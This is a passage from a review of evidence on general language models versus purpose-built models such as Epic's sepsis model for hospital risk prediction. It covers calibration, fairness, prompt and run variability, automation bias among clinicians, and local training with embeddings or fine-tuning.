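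A later study of nine hospitals is better evidence that location matters. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the study's results by hospital, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of stays, had the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56, while two hospitals with sepsis in fewer than 5% of stays had AUROCs of 0.72. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the Epic sepsis model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The study's researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

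These results also show why the prevalence formula would not have been enough. Prevalence alone does not affect the AUROC, so if the hospitals had differed only in how common sepsis was, the AUROC would have been about the same at all nine.

Epic released a second version in 2022, built from boosted trees that each health system can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions at four health systems, across 227,091 hospital visits. The table puts their results beside the earlier ones, although the studies did not all define sepsis in the same way:

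| Version | Where tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three sites, reported by Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| 1 | University of Michigan, 2018 to 2019 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Nine hospitals, 2020 to 2022 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| 1 | Four health systems, 2023 to 2025 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| 2, tuned locally | The same four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The second version did better at every site, but the sites still differed. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to use an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could use 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Even with thresholds set locally, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The results also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's cases. Because all four systems had tuned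 the model, the study does not show how much of the improvement came from tuning rather than better design.

Even a locally trained model's measured performance depends on how the outcome is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version at Mass General Brigham, after it was trained on about 250,000 hospital visits from that health system. The same predictions had an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official sepsis definitions the researchers used. A general model has this problem too, because a clinician who asks about the risk of "sepsis" has not specified a definition.

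Some purpose-built models perform almost as well in external tests as in their developers' own. Patel and colleagues pooled the external tests of Epic's deterioration model and found an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's tests. For Epic's readmission model, the AUROC was 0.70 in external tests and 0.73 in Epic's.

### What the objection shows

Epic's history shows that a purpose-built model is not necessarily safe. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model. A hospital that runs an untested purpose-built model has no good reason to feel safer than one that uses GPT.

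The objection shows that an imported purpose-built model can also fail the third premise, but not that a general model satisfies it. In an important respect, a general model resembles the first version of Epic's model more than the second, because every hospital gets the same model, with no fitting to its own patients. Epic addressed this problem by letting hospitals train the second version on their own records.

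Purpose-built models can learn patterns in how a hospital works as well as patterns of disease, which is partly why they perform well locally and are less reliable elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues cite a network that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients who were similar in age, pain and other respects, and had been through similar hospital processes, including the same type of scanner, the AUROC fell to 0.52. Much of the network's apparent skill had come from clues such as which scanner staff had used. Such clues can mislead a model at another hospital, and a general model asked about a patient's written record has had less opportunity to learn them.

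General models may therefore lose less performance when they move to a new hospital, but the comparisons so far do not settle this, because nearly all of them test the purpose-built model on patients from the hospital where it was trained. For a hospital with plenty of its own data, that is the right comparison, and the third premise mostly fails for operational outcomes such as admission and discharge. A small hospital would need to compare a general model with a purpose-built model trained elsewhere, testing both on its own patients.

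### Patient groups within one hospital

A model that works for a hospital's patients as a whole can still fail for a smaller group of them. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the sepsis model had an overall AUROC of 0.89 under the sepsis definition it was trained on, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About 68% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Those patients are easy to rank low, which raises the overall AUROC without helping staff choose among the patients who stay.

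Differences by sex and race were smaller. The AUROC was 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men, and 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients. Wong and colleagues compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity in their four health systems, and found that it mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group. However, their definition of sepsis requires that staff ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. If clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group, the study will count those patients as not having sepsis, and the model will appear to be right when it misses them too.

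A patient's stated race, sex or income might also change a general model's prediction for no good medical reason. A tester can check this by copying a record, changing only that detail and running both versions several times, because the model's answers can vary even when the record stays the same. A consistent difference shows that the detail affects the prediction, but the effect may be justified, since sex is a risk factor for many diseases and poverty can make readmission more likely. To judge whether it is, a hospital has to compare the predictions for each group with that group's outcomes.

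Brown and colleagues ran a cruder version of this test by removing demographic details. On the ICU task, the boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.894 with or without those details. GPT-4's AUROC fell from 0.610 to 0.530 when it was given five example patients, but barely changed when it was given none. On the discharge task, GPT-4 without examples improved slightly. The researchers took the drops as a sign that language models may rely on demographic information. The results are too inconsistent to show how much, and other features in the records could have stood in for the missing details.

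### Why a weak model can score as fair

The same study found that GPT-4 was the fairest model tested. Brown and colleagues compared it with the boosted trees on two measures of fairness, in two datasets, by race, sex and age, and GPT-4 was significantly fairer in all 12 comparisons. It was also far worse at the task, and the two results are probably connected.

One of their measures, the average absolute odds difference, compares how often a model flags patients in two groups. It averages the gap among patients who have the outcome with the gap among patients who do not, and zero is perfectly fair. Here is how an accurate model might compare with a coin toss:

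| | Accurate model | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Men with the outcome who are flagged | 90% | 50% |
| Women with the outcome who are flagged | 80% | 50% |
| Men without the outcome who are flagged | 10% | 50% |
| Women without the outcome who are flagged | 6% | 50% |
| Average absolute odds difference | 0.07 | 0 |

The coin toss gets a perfect score because it is equally uninformative for every group. But women are better off with the accurate model, which finds 80% of the women who need help and raises far fewer false alarms. GPT-4 was better than a coin toss, but it ranked patients so poorly that there was little room for it to serve one group much better than another.

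Their other measure, statistical parity, compares the share of each group that a model flags, whether or not those patients have the outcome. It can penalise an accurate model when the outcome is more common in one group. At Mass General Brigham, 3.6% of visits by men and 2.4% of visits by women involved sepsis, so an accurate model should flag a larger share of men.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 predicts so poorly that it would be hard to justify using it on grounds of fairness. The fairness advantage was also inconsistent across language models. GPT-3.5 was fairer than the trees in only 6 of the 12 comparisons, and an earlier study they cite found conventional models fairer than GPT-3.5 on two of three datasets.

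A weakness of local training is that a purpose-built model learns whatever biases are in the hospital's records. If staff have tended to discharge uninsured patients too early, a model trained to predict discharge will accurately predict early discharge for them. A general model has not learned that hospital's habits and might not repeat them, although it may have picked up other biases from its training text. Hospitals should consider whether they want staff to act on predictions that accurately reflect past practice, especially for operational outcomes such as discharge.

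## Repeated answers, explanations and the people who rely on them

The fourth premise is that a general model's answers are repeatable and that users can catch the errors. If the answers vary, users' judgement matters more, because they usually see only one of the answers the model might have given.

A model can give a different answer when someone repeats a question or rewords it, when the company updates the model, or when the patient's record is incomplete or in a different order. Hospitals can control some of these causes better than others, but few studies separate them.

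### The same question asked again

A chat model normally picks each word at random, with likelier words picked more often. One different word early in an answer can lead to a different argument and a different percentage. Users of some models can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature setting, but Zambrano Chaves and colleagues note that users can't do this with reasoning models such as GPT-5.6-Sol.

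Heston and Lewis (2024), in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, ran an early test with 10,000 imaginary patients for each of two point scores, TIMI and HEART, which emergency doctors use to judge the risk of a serious cardiac event. They gave ChatGPT-4 the same patients in five separate sessions. Its scores correlated closely with the standard ones (0.90 for TIMI and 0.93 for HEART) but differed from them in 45% and 48% of cases.

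ChatGPT-4 in effect used a different formula in each session. TIMI adds one point if the patient took aspirin in the past week, but one session's formula added 0.7 points and another subtracted 0.35. When Heston and Lewis supplied 44 details from each patient's history and examination, with no standard score to follow, the correlation between sessions was only 0.605. The patients' features were random, but warning signs tend to occur together in real patients, so different formulas would probably give similar results more often. ChatGPT-4 is also long out of date.

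The same pattern appears in a much newer model. Li ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on the 111 patients with knee osteoarthritis and reports two correlations between runs, 0.982 and 0.965, where 1 is perfect. Yet the runs agreed exactly for only 31.5% and 6.3% of patients. The correlations were still high because the patients differed far more from each other than one patient's scores did from run to run.

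Neither figure measures how often a second run would change what staff do. Suppose five runs put one patient's risk at 6%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 10%. At Kaiser's threshold of 8%, three of those runs would lead to a nurse's visit and two would not. The correlation between runs could still be nearly perfect on a ward where risks range from 1% to 90%. The inconsistency would mostly affect patients close to the threshold, because those far from it would get the same response every time.

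The results for cancer survival are more reassuring. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol three times on the MSK-CHORD patients. The standard deviation of a patient's predicted survival across runs averaged 0.23 years, just under three months, and the c-index barely changed. The model's average error for lung cancer in that dataset was about ten times as large, so randomness between runs was a small part of the error.

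A hospital can also average several runs. If the runs are independent and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so four runs would halve the spread at four times the cost. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the runs share, which is why gpt-oss-120b remained badly calibrated in the *TRIAGE* tests even with ten answers per patient.

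### Four prompts for the same 435 patients

*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared four ways of asking ChatGPT to predict whether intensive care patients with a brain haemorrhage would die in hospital. The researchers had earlier trained an XGBoost model on 1,016 patients from three hospitals. They tested it and ChatGPT on another 435 patients from the same hospitals, of whom 86 died. Both models received the same 18 items from the time of admission to intensive care, such as the pupils' reaction to light, the level of consciousness and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure.

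The researchers used ChatGPT's website in March 2026, when the model was GPT-5.3 Instant. They used a zero-shot prompt, a few-shot prompt, a prompt with instructions to reason step by step, and one that combined examples with those instructions. The table shows what would happen if staff responded to every patient with a predicted risk of at least 50%. The counts follow from the published rates:

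| Model and prompt | AUROC | Deaths missed, of 86 | False alarms among 349 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.874 | 3 | 154 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot | 0.861 | 1 | 216 |
| ChatGPT, step by step | 0.868 | 9 | 123 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot and step by step | 0.864 | 9 | 115 |
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 36 | 17 |

ChatGPT ranked patients almost equally well with all four prompts, as measured by AUROC. But specificity, the share of survivors who did not trigger an alarm, ranged from 0.38 to 0.67. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed that the worst prompt produced nearly twice as many false alarms as the best.

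At a threshold of 50%, XGBoost raised only 17 false alarms but missed 36 deaths. That threshold is too high for a model whose predictions reflect a death rate of about 20%, so the researchers also chose a threshold for each model and prompt that balanced missed deaths against false alarms. At its threshold of 16%, XGBoost missed 15 deaths and raised 60 false alarms. ChatGPT's thresholds were between 74% and 88%, and with every prompt it missed 21 or 22 deaths and raised 84 to 88 false alarms. XGBoost was still better, but by much less than at the 50% threshold.

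Those thresholds would be hard to use without software that keeps the prompt the same. The balanced threshold was 86% for the zero-shot prompt and 74% for the prompt that combined examples with step-by-step reasoning. A clinician who kept using the 86% threshold after switching to the second prompt would miss some patients who needed attention.

Kuo and colleagues did not analyse calibration, but their results show that ChatGPT's percentages were too high on average. Even with the prompt that produced the fewest alarms, ChatGPT put 192 patients at 50% or more, which implies at least 96 deaths among them, but only 86 of all 435 patients died. MedJev's error was in the same direction. However, the prompt asked ChatGPT for a "relative" likelihood of death, so its percentages may not represent absolute risks.

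The study has other weaknesses. All of the few-shot examples were patients who died, which may have pushed the estimates up. The researchers submitted all 435 patients in one batch, so the other patients may have affected each answer. A clinician would normally ask about one patient at a time. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so some of the difference between prompts could be ordinary variation between runs. XGBoost had the advantage of being trained on data from patients at the same hospitals.

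More careful wording does not reliably help either. *ClinicRealm* includes a prompt with better formatting and clearer instructions, and GPT-5 ranked the Tongji COVID-19 patients less well with it than with the basic prompt. Some smaller models, however, often gave a usable answer only with the improved prompt. A hospital can remove most of this variation by building one tested prompt into its record software, but not when clinicians type their own questions into a chat window.

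### Updates and incomplete records

A company can replace the model behind a chat window without the user doing anything. Kuo and colleagues had to identify GPT-5.3 Instant from OpenAI's public documentation because the website did not show the exact version. Anyone who repeats their test now cannot be sure that they are using the same model.

There is little evidence on how much updates change risk estimates, but in Brown and colleagues' older comparison, GPT-4 ranked patients better than GPT-3.5 on the ICU task and had a much worse Brier score. After a similar update, a hospital could notice the better ranking but not realise that its old threshold no longer worked. Purpose-built models carry this risk too, because vendors also update them. A hospital that runs its own copy of either kind of model can at least decide when to update it.

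The order of information in a record can change a chat model's risk estimate, but not a logistic regression's. *ClinicRealm* found that general models were sensitive to order and layout when they received both measurements and notes. A list of measurements worked best before the note. When the note came first, the measurements had to be in full sentences to maintain performance. Two clinicians who paste the same information in different orders could therefore get different risk estimates.

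The effect of missing information is harder to assess. The developers filled gaps in the conventional models' data with the last recorded value, while the general models received a code for "not a number". This comparison does not show how a missing value changes a general model's estimate. The nearest evidence comes from Brown and colleagues, who removed demographic details and found inconsistent effects on GPT-4. In a chat window, the user decides what to leave out, often without knowing what the model would have used.

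### Whether explanations reveal errors

The best argument for tolerating some inconsistency is that a chat model can explain its answer. A clinician who reads the explanation might notice a mistake they would miss if they saw only a percentage. This works only if the model's reasons for a bad prediction are visibly bad.

Five clinicians rated explanations from the best-performing general model on each of four *ClinicRealm* tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. For accuracy and safety, explanations of death predictions based on finished discharge summaries scored highest, at 4.30, but those summaries already contain strong clues to the outcome. Explanations of readmission risk based on the same kind of document scored lowest, at 2.80, even though general models were clearly better than GatorTron at ranking patients by readmission risk from notes.

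The developers then examined errors in 100 explanations, 60 of which accompanied false alarms. In 17 of the 60, at least one clinician found a factual error, such as incorrect data or an illness the patient did not have, which a doctor could catch by checking the chart. But the clinicians found no error of any listed kind in at least 33 of the 60, so those false alarms came with explanations that looked sound. Some of those alarms may not have been mistakes, since four in ten patients with a true 60% risk of death survive.

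The developers also write that missed cases typically involve flawed logic, in which the model names the right risk factors but underestimates their combined effect. Their sample contained only one missed case, so the evidence for this pattern is anecdotal.

In the *TRIAGE* tests, general models typically cited evidence for the outcome they had chosen and left out evidence against it, although ICU patients often show signs of recovery and deterioration at the same time. Even if every fact in such an explanation is true, the reader still has to search the chart for what it omits. To address this, *TRIAGE* proposes training a model to write a separate case for each outcome and then answer without stating a verdict first. Across five datasets, this cut the average calibration error by 83% compared with the strongest competing method based on a language model. Because the training uses patients'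 outcomes, the resulting model is purpose-built.

Even a balanced explanation may not describe what produced the percentage. Kuo and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rank the 18 items by importance and compared its list with the items that most affected XGBoost's predictions. The rank correlation was between 0.32 and 0.47 depending on the prompt, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. ChatGPT put the motor part of the consciousness score near the top, while XGBoost hardly used it. This does not prove ChatGPT wrong, because XGBoost may have obtained the same information from the other parts of the score, and 18 items are too few for a precise comparison. But ChatGPT's list reflects what is medically plausible in general at least as much as what predicted death in those hospitals.

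Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, found a more direct sign that the reasons a model gives can change while its predictions stay nearly the same. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small and older model, to predict kidney injury in 300 MIMIC patients and to name the five most important factors for each. Its first factor matched XGBoost's in only 2% of patients. When the researchers put XGBoost's factors into the prompt, the match rose to 38%, but accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%.

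The model's stated confidence was no more useful, because it did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Without solved examples, confidence averaged 86% and accuracy was 49%. With them, confidence averaged 94% and accuracy was 68%. A larger current model would probably do better, but a hospital should test whether a model's stated confidence is lower when its answers are wrong before letting staff rely on it.

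### Whether clinicians overrule wrong advice

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when other information contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias. Most experiments on it deliberately give participants wrong diagnoses or treatments rather than wrong risk estimates, so they provide only indirect evidence about risk prediction.

Relying on AI advice often leads to bad results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians, whatever their attitude to AI, gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as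 highly sensitive to it.

Wrong advice from a language model can still mislead physicians who have been trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which taught them to evaluate its output critically. Half received unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o on six written cases. The other half received advice on the same cases, but the researchers had put errors into three of them. Diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower in the second group after adjustment. If the errors reduced accuracy only on those three cases, accuracy on them was about 28 points lower.

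Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether explanations help doctors diagnose more accurately. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some radiologists had no help, and others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The step-by-step reasons raised accuracy the most, by 12 percentage points compared with no help.

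When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists' answers matched it about 30% of the time if it came with step-by-step reasons and 25% to 31% of the time if it came alone. These figures give little support to the researchers' conclusion that such reasons help physicians correct the model's errors. Part of the overall gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The ranked list was clearly worse, with 63% to 80% of answers matching its first choice when that choice was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

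Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive care unit. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 physicians choose drug and fluid doses for a mannequin with sepsis, then showed them a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. The physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those they took to a colleague for a second opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. Eye-tracking of half the group suggests that the explanations did little to help them stop unsafe recommendations. Physicians did not look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe, and did not go back to the chart or monitor more either.

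The unsafe doses in that experiment were extreme, and the physicians had already chosen their own doses. A wrong risk estimate is rarely so obvious. An experienced doctor can recognize a dangerous dose, but a patient given a risk estimate of 20% looks much the same as one given 8%.

Clinicians who commit to an estimate first still seem to be swayed when the advice is a forecast. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, asked 51 oncologists how long three patients with lung cancer would live, then showed them a one-sentence forecast from an imaginary algorithm. The share of estimates close to those of a published index, adjusted for newer treatments, rose by about 21 percentage points from 55%. The algorithm always agreed with the index, so the oncologists were right to follow it. But they could not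 check the forecast, and a wrong one might have swayed them just as easily. Their recommendations for palliative care and advance planning hardly changed, so a change in a doctor's estimate does not always affect the care they recommend.

Evidence from practice is also less alarming than the laboratory results. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who did not. The doctors were apparently not copying the assessment, but they may have been ignoring it. The result also does not show how they would have responded to a wrong one.

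Doctors can also make mistakes by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. This is a reasonable argument for doctors to interfere less with a model's diagnoses, but a weak one for risk percentages, because general models' percentages have often been several times too high and doctors are supposed to catch such errors.

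### Estimates that are too high or too low

An overestimate causes harm when it leads staff to review patients who do not need it, order tests that carry their own risks, or fill an ICU bed that another patient needs. With Kuo and colleagues' few-shot prompt, 216 of 301 alarms (72%) would have been for patients who survived. Nurses who get that many false alarms may start responding slowly or not at all, and overestimates for some patients would then endanger others.

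Underestimating a patient's risk can cause harm by keeping the patient below the threshold that would prompt someone to open the chart. Heston and Lewis's chest-pain test shows how this could occur. Doctors use a low HEART score to identify patients who can safely go home. ChatGPT-4 placed 2,405 simulated patients in the low-risk group, but 581 of them, nearly a quarter, belonged in a higher one.

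Human review therefore mostly catches overestimates of risk. In a system like Kaiser's, a nurse who responds to an alert can discover that the patient is well, but she has no reason to visit a patient who should have triggered an alert and didn't. Even a perfectly vigilant clinician would catch most underestimates only by chance. A clinician who asks a chatbot about one patient at a time could notice both kinds of error, but only if they already doubt the estimate.

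### Patients who ask how long they have

Patients can ask for a prognosis without any of these checks. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026) describes patients using chatbots to understand test results and explore treatments. Someone who uploads a cancer report may well then ask how long they will live.

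IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told Dying Mum She Had 'Years' Left* (2026) reports a daughter's allegation that ChatGPT misinterpreted her mother's cancer records, gave false reassurance about the prognosis and discouraged urgent family conversations before her mother died. A single allegation cannot show how common such answers are, but it describes a harm that an accuracy score would miss, since a family that expects years may put off these conversations until it is too late.

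By contrast, GPT-5.6-Sol underestimated the chance of long survival on average. A patient who believes an estimate that is too short might refuse a worthwhile treatment or give up work early. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also warn of psychological harm, and of insurers or clinicians using such estimates to deny care.

A model can be too pessimistic on average and still give some patients false hope. If GPT-5.6-Sol's weaker ranking means its estimates stay too close to the typical course, they will be too short for someone doing unusually well and too long for someone declining quickly, who has the least time to discover the mistake.

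The survival study used tidy paragraphs of clinical facts as prompts, so it did not test what happens in real conversations, where patients choose what to mention. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, point out that people may emphasise the symptoms that fit the explanation they prefer, which limits the information the model has to work with. For example, a frightened patient could describe a good week and leave out their weight loss.

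Doctors' prognoses are not a very high standard to beat. Parikh and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians significantly overestimate the prognosis for up to 70% of their patients, and Zambrano Chaves and colleagues note that many avoid giving a precise figure at all. A patient who would otherwise hear nothing may be better off with a rough account of the typical course. But an oncologist who was too hopeful at first can later see that the patient has lost weight and can no longer climb the stairs, and can raise the subject again. A chatbot can revise its estimate only if the patient comes back, reports the change and asks.

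## Training a general model on local data or pairing it with a purpose-built one

Besides asking a chat model for a percentage or using a conventional model alone, a hospital can fit a small classifier to the language model's internal representation of each patient, continue training the language model on past patients, or have the language model read the record while a purpose-built model calculates the risk. These designs differ in which of the four premises they help with and in how many local patient outcomes the hospital has to collect.

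### Turning a record into an embedding

Embeddings, the lists of numbers (or vectors) into which a language model converts text, are similar for texts with similar meanings, so "heart attack" lies close to "myocardial infarction" even though the two share no words. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, used embeddings to make predictions from structured records in three steps:

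1. Software writes out each code in the record as text, one event per line, with a value and unit where there is one, such as "Type 2 diabetes" or "Creatinine: 1.4 mg/dL". If a code occurs several times, the software keeps only the latest.
2. A general-purpose language model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, receives this list with a short instruction about the task and turns it into a single vector. The model's own weights do not change.
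3. A logistic regression, fitted to patients with known outcomes, converts the vector into a risk, just as Kaiser's converts blood tests and vital signs.

Researchers call the third step linear probing. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) notes that it takes little compute because each record passes through the large model only once and the model needs no fine-tuning.

The regression, rather than the language model, estimates how likely the outcome is, so the average predicted risk matches the outcome rate among the patients used to fit the regression. If those patients are local, the regression's weights also reflect local practices, such as a rule about who stays overnight. The ranking of patients by risk can improve too, as it did in the epilepsy study described earlier.

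Embeddings help with only half of the fourth premise. The same record should produce the same vector, and therefore the same risk, as long as the hospital keeps the same version of the language model. If a vendor replaces that model, the new vectors mean something different and the weights fitted to the old vectors no longer apply. Errors become harder to catch because no single number in the vector stands for creatinine or age, so a clinician cannot see which finding raised the risk.

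### Embeddings against a health-record model

Hegselmann and colleagues compared their embeddings with CLMBR-T-Base, a network pretrained on patient records from Stanford Medicine. CLMBR also turns a patient's history into a vector for a logistic regression, but it reads codes, not text. The test covered 15 tasks on Stanford patients, including long stays, abnormal laboratory results, new diagnoses and chest X-ray findings:

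| Input and classifier | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 embeddings, logistic regression | 0.769 |
| CLMBR vectors, logistic regression | 0.769 |
| Counts of each patient's codes, boosted trees | 0.777 |
| Qwen3 embeddings and CLMBR vectors together | 0.788 |

Tying with CLMBR is a good result for the general model, because CLMBR was tested at the institution whose records it was trained on. But boosted trees trained on code counts did slightly better than either, so a hospital with plenty of labelled patients would gain little ranking ability from the embeddings alone. The gain from combining the two vectors suggests that each contains some information the other lacks.

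The embeddings had a clearer advantage on UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers, where they averaged 0.751 and CLMBR averaged 0.736. CLMBR has a fixed vocabulary, and only 16% of the codes in the UK Biobank data could be matched to it. The language model could use any code that had a description, because the description can be entered as text. When the researchers restricted it to the codes CLMBR could read, its score fell to between 0.736 and 0.751. Its lead therefore came partly from using more of each record and partly from performing better on unfamiliar patients. This helps with the third premise, at least where hospitals record the same thing in different ways.

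On the same equipment, the purpose-built CLMBR encoded the Stanford benchmark in 6 minutes, while the general-purpose Qwen3 took 21 hours and 49 minutes, about 218 times as long. A hospital that predicts readmission once, at discharge, could probably accept the extra computing time, but it would be much harder to justify for a system like Kaiser's, which updates every ward patient's risk each hour.

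### Fine-tuning on past patients

Unlike linear probing, fine-tuning changes the language model itself. Recent comparisons give little evidence that it works better. Hegselmann and colleagues found that fine-tuned versions of their models did not outperform the unchanged embeddings.

*Disease Risk Prediction Using Structured EHR Data*, a preprint from April 2026, compares all three approaches. The researchers predicted pancreatic cancer and, in people with diabetes, heart failure. They fine-tuned general models from the Mistral and Llama families and two health-record models, CLMBR and Med-BERT, the latter pretrained on sequences of diagnosis codes. With more than 30,000 patients, the health-record models had an AUROC less than one percentage point higher than the general models.

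On the smaller pancreatic cancer dataset, with 3,810 patients and 199 cases, Llama-3.1-70B had an AUROC of 0.861 and Med-BERT 0.853, a difference that chance could explain. But Med-BERT had the higher AUPRC, 0.559 compared with 0.411, so a larger share of the patients it ranked near the top for risk had cancer. AUROC alone does not show this difference, which matters a great deal if everyone near the top is sent for a scan.

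Feeding embeddings to a simple classifier gave the best results, reaching an AUROC above 0.90 with Qwen3 and an AUPRC of 0.66 with GPT-OSS 20B. Fine-tuning may have done worse because it adjusts far more weights than a small classifier has, so it can more easily fit chance patterns in a few hundred cases. The researchers judged the models by AUROC and AUPRC, neither of which measures whether the predicted risks match actual rates.

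The case for fine-tuning is stronger where much of the information is in notes. Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, wrote each patient's measurements out as text, placed them next to the clinical note and fine-tuned language models on the result. One task was to predict which of 1,516 kidney transplant recipients at a German centre would lose the transplanted kidney within 360 days of a clinic visit. The fine-tuned models outperformed the boosted-tree system that the centre uses. The researchers trained on the earliest 70% of the records and tested on the latest 20%, which is closer to real use than a random split, but the test records came from the same centre as the training data.

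A general model fine-tuned on data from a few thousand patients can perform about as well as conventional models. In a study described by Vanderbilt University Medical Center, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict which of 2,364 cancer patients would stop taking their medication early. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 87%, compared with 83% for the closest conventional model. The researchers called the performance comparable.

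Some of what a model learns from health records carries over to new data. *EHR-R1* (2025) presents a 72-billion-parameter language model trained on a range of health-record tasks. When given no examples, it ranked patients by risk more accurately than general models of similar size on the Stanford benchmark, which it was not trained on. A small hospital could use such a model but would still need its own patients' outcomes to check the predicted risks.

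### Training on what the notes report later

Labelling outcomes usually takes the most work, because someone has to define each outcome and find it in the records. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, tried to get the labels automatically from free-text notes. They put the notes from each of 702 MIMIC-III admissions in chronological order and picked a random moment before discharge. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the notes from before that moment and wrote questions about what might happen next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. Gemini then used the later notes to answer each question yes or no. This produced 6,900 questions, about ten per admission.

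The researchers used 6,400 of the questions to train gpt-oss-120b, an open general-purpose model. They left its weights alone and trained a small add-on called an adapter. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning and a probability $p$, and received a reward that depended on the outcome $y$ (1 for yes, 0 for no):

$$r = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

If a patient's real risk is $q$ and the model states a risk of $p$, the average value of this reward is $q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ equals $q$. For a patient with a real risk of 8%, the average reward is −0.28 for a stated risk of 8%, −0.38 for 1% and −0.88 for 60%. Training therefore discourages inflated percentages like the one MedJev gave.

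These are the results on the other 500 questions:

| Model | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.699 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.799 | 0.040 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, untrained on these questions | 0.795 | 0.042 | 0.146 |
| 24.8% for every question | 0.5 | Not given | 0.200 |

Before training, gpt-oss-120b's Brier score was hardly better than that of guessing the same probability every time. Training improved it to about GPT-5's level, which is useful to a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers and decide when to update it. The trained model scored slightly better than GPT-5, but the 500 questions came from only about 50 admissions, too few to show a real difference.

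Despite its low calibration errors, the model could be poorly calibrated for individual outcomes or in routine hospital use. Turtel and colleagues report the errors for all questions together, so probabilities that are too high for death and too low for transfusions could cancel out. Gemini also generated the questions from the patients' notes, so the questions about dialysis were presumably mostly for patients whose kidneys were failing. The answer was yes for a quarter of all questions, but that rate depends on which questions Gemini generated. If staff asked about dialysis for every patient, the answer would be yes far less often, and the training would not have taught the model how much less.

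The labels could also miss events that nobody wrote down, because Gemini assigned a yes label only if the later notes contained enough evidence. All three researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software they used for the training. Still, the method addresses an obstacle, and a hospital could check a sample of the labels by hand.

### Generative models trained on health records

Some newer purpose-built models are trained on millions of records to generate a patient's possible futures. They estimate the risk of an outcome as the share of those futures in which it occurs. One such model can predict any event in its vocabulary without separate training for each, which makes a chat model's ability to answer any question much less distinctive.

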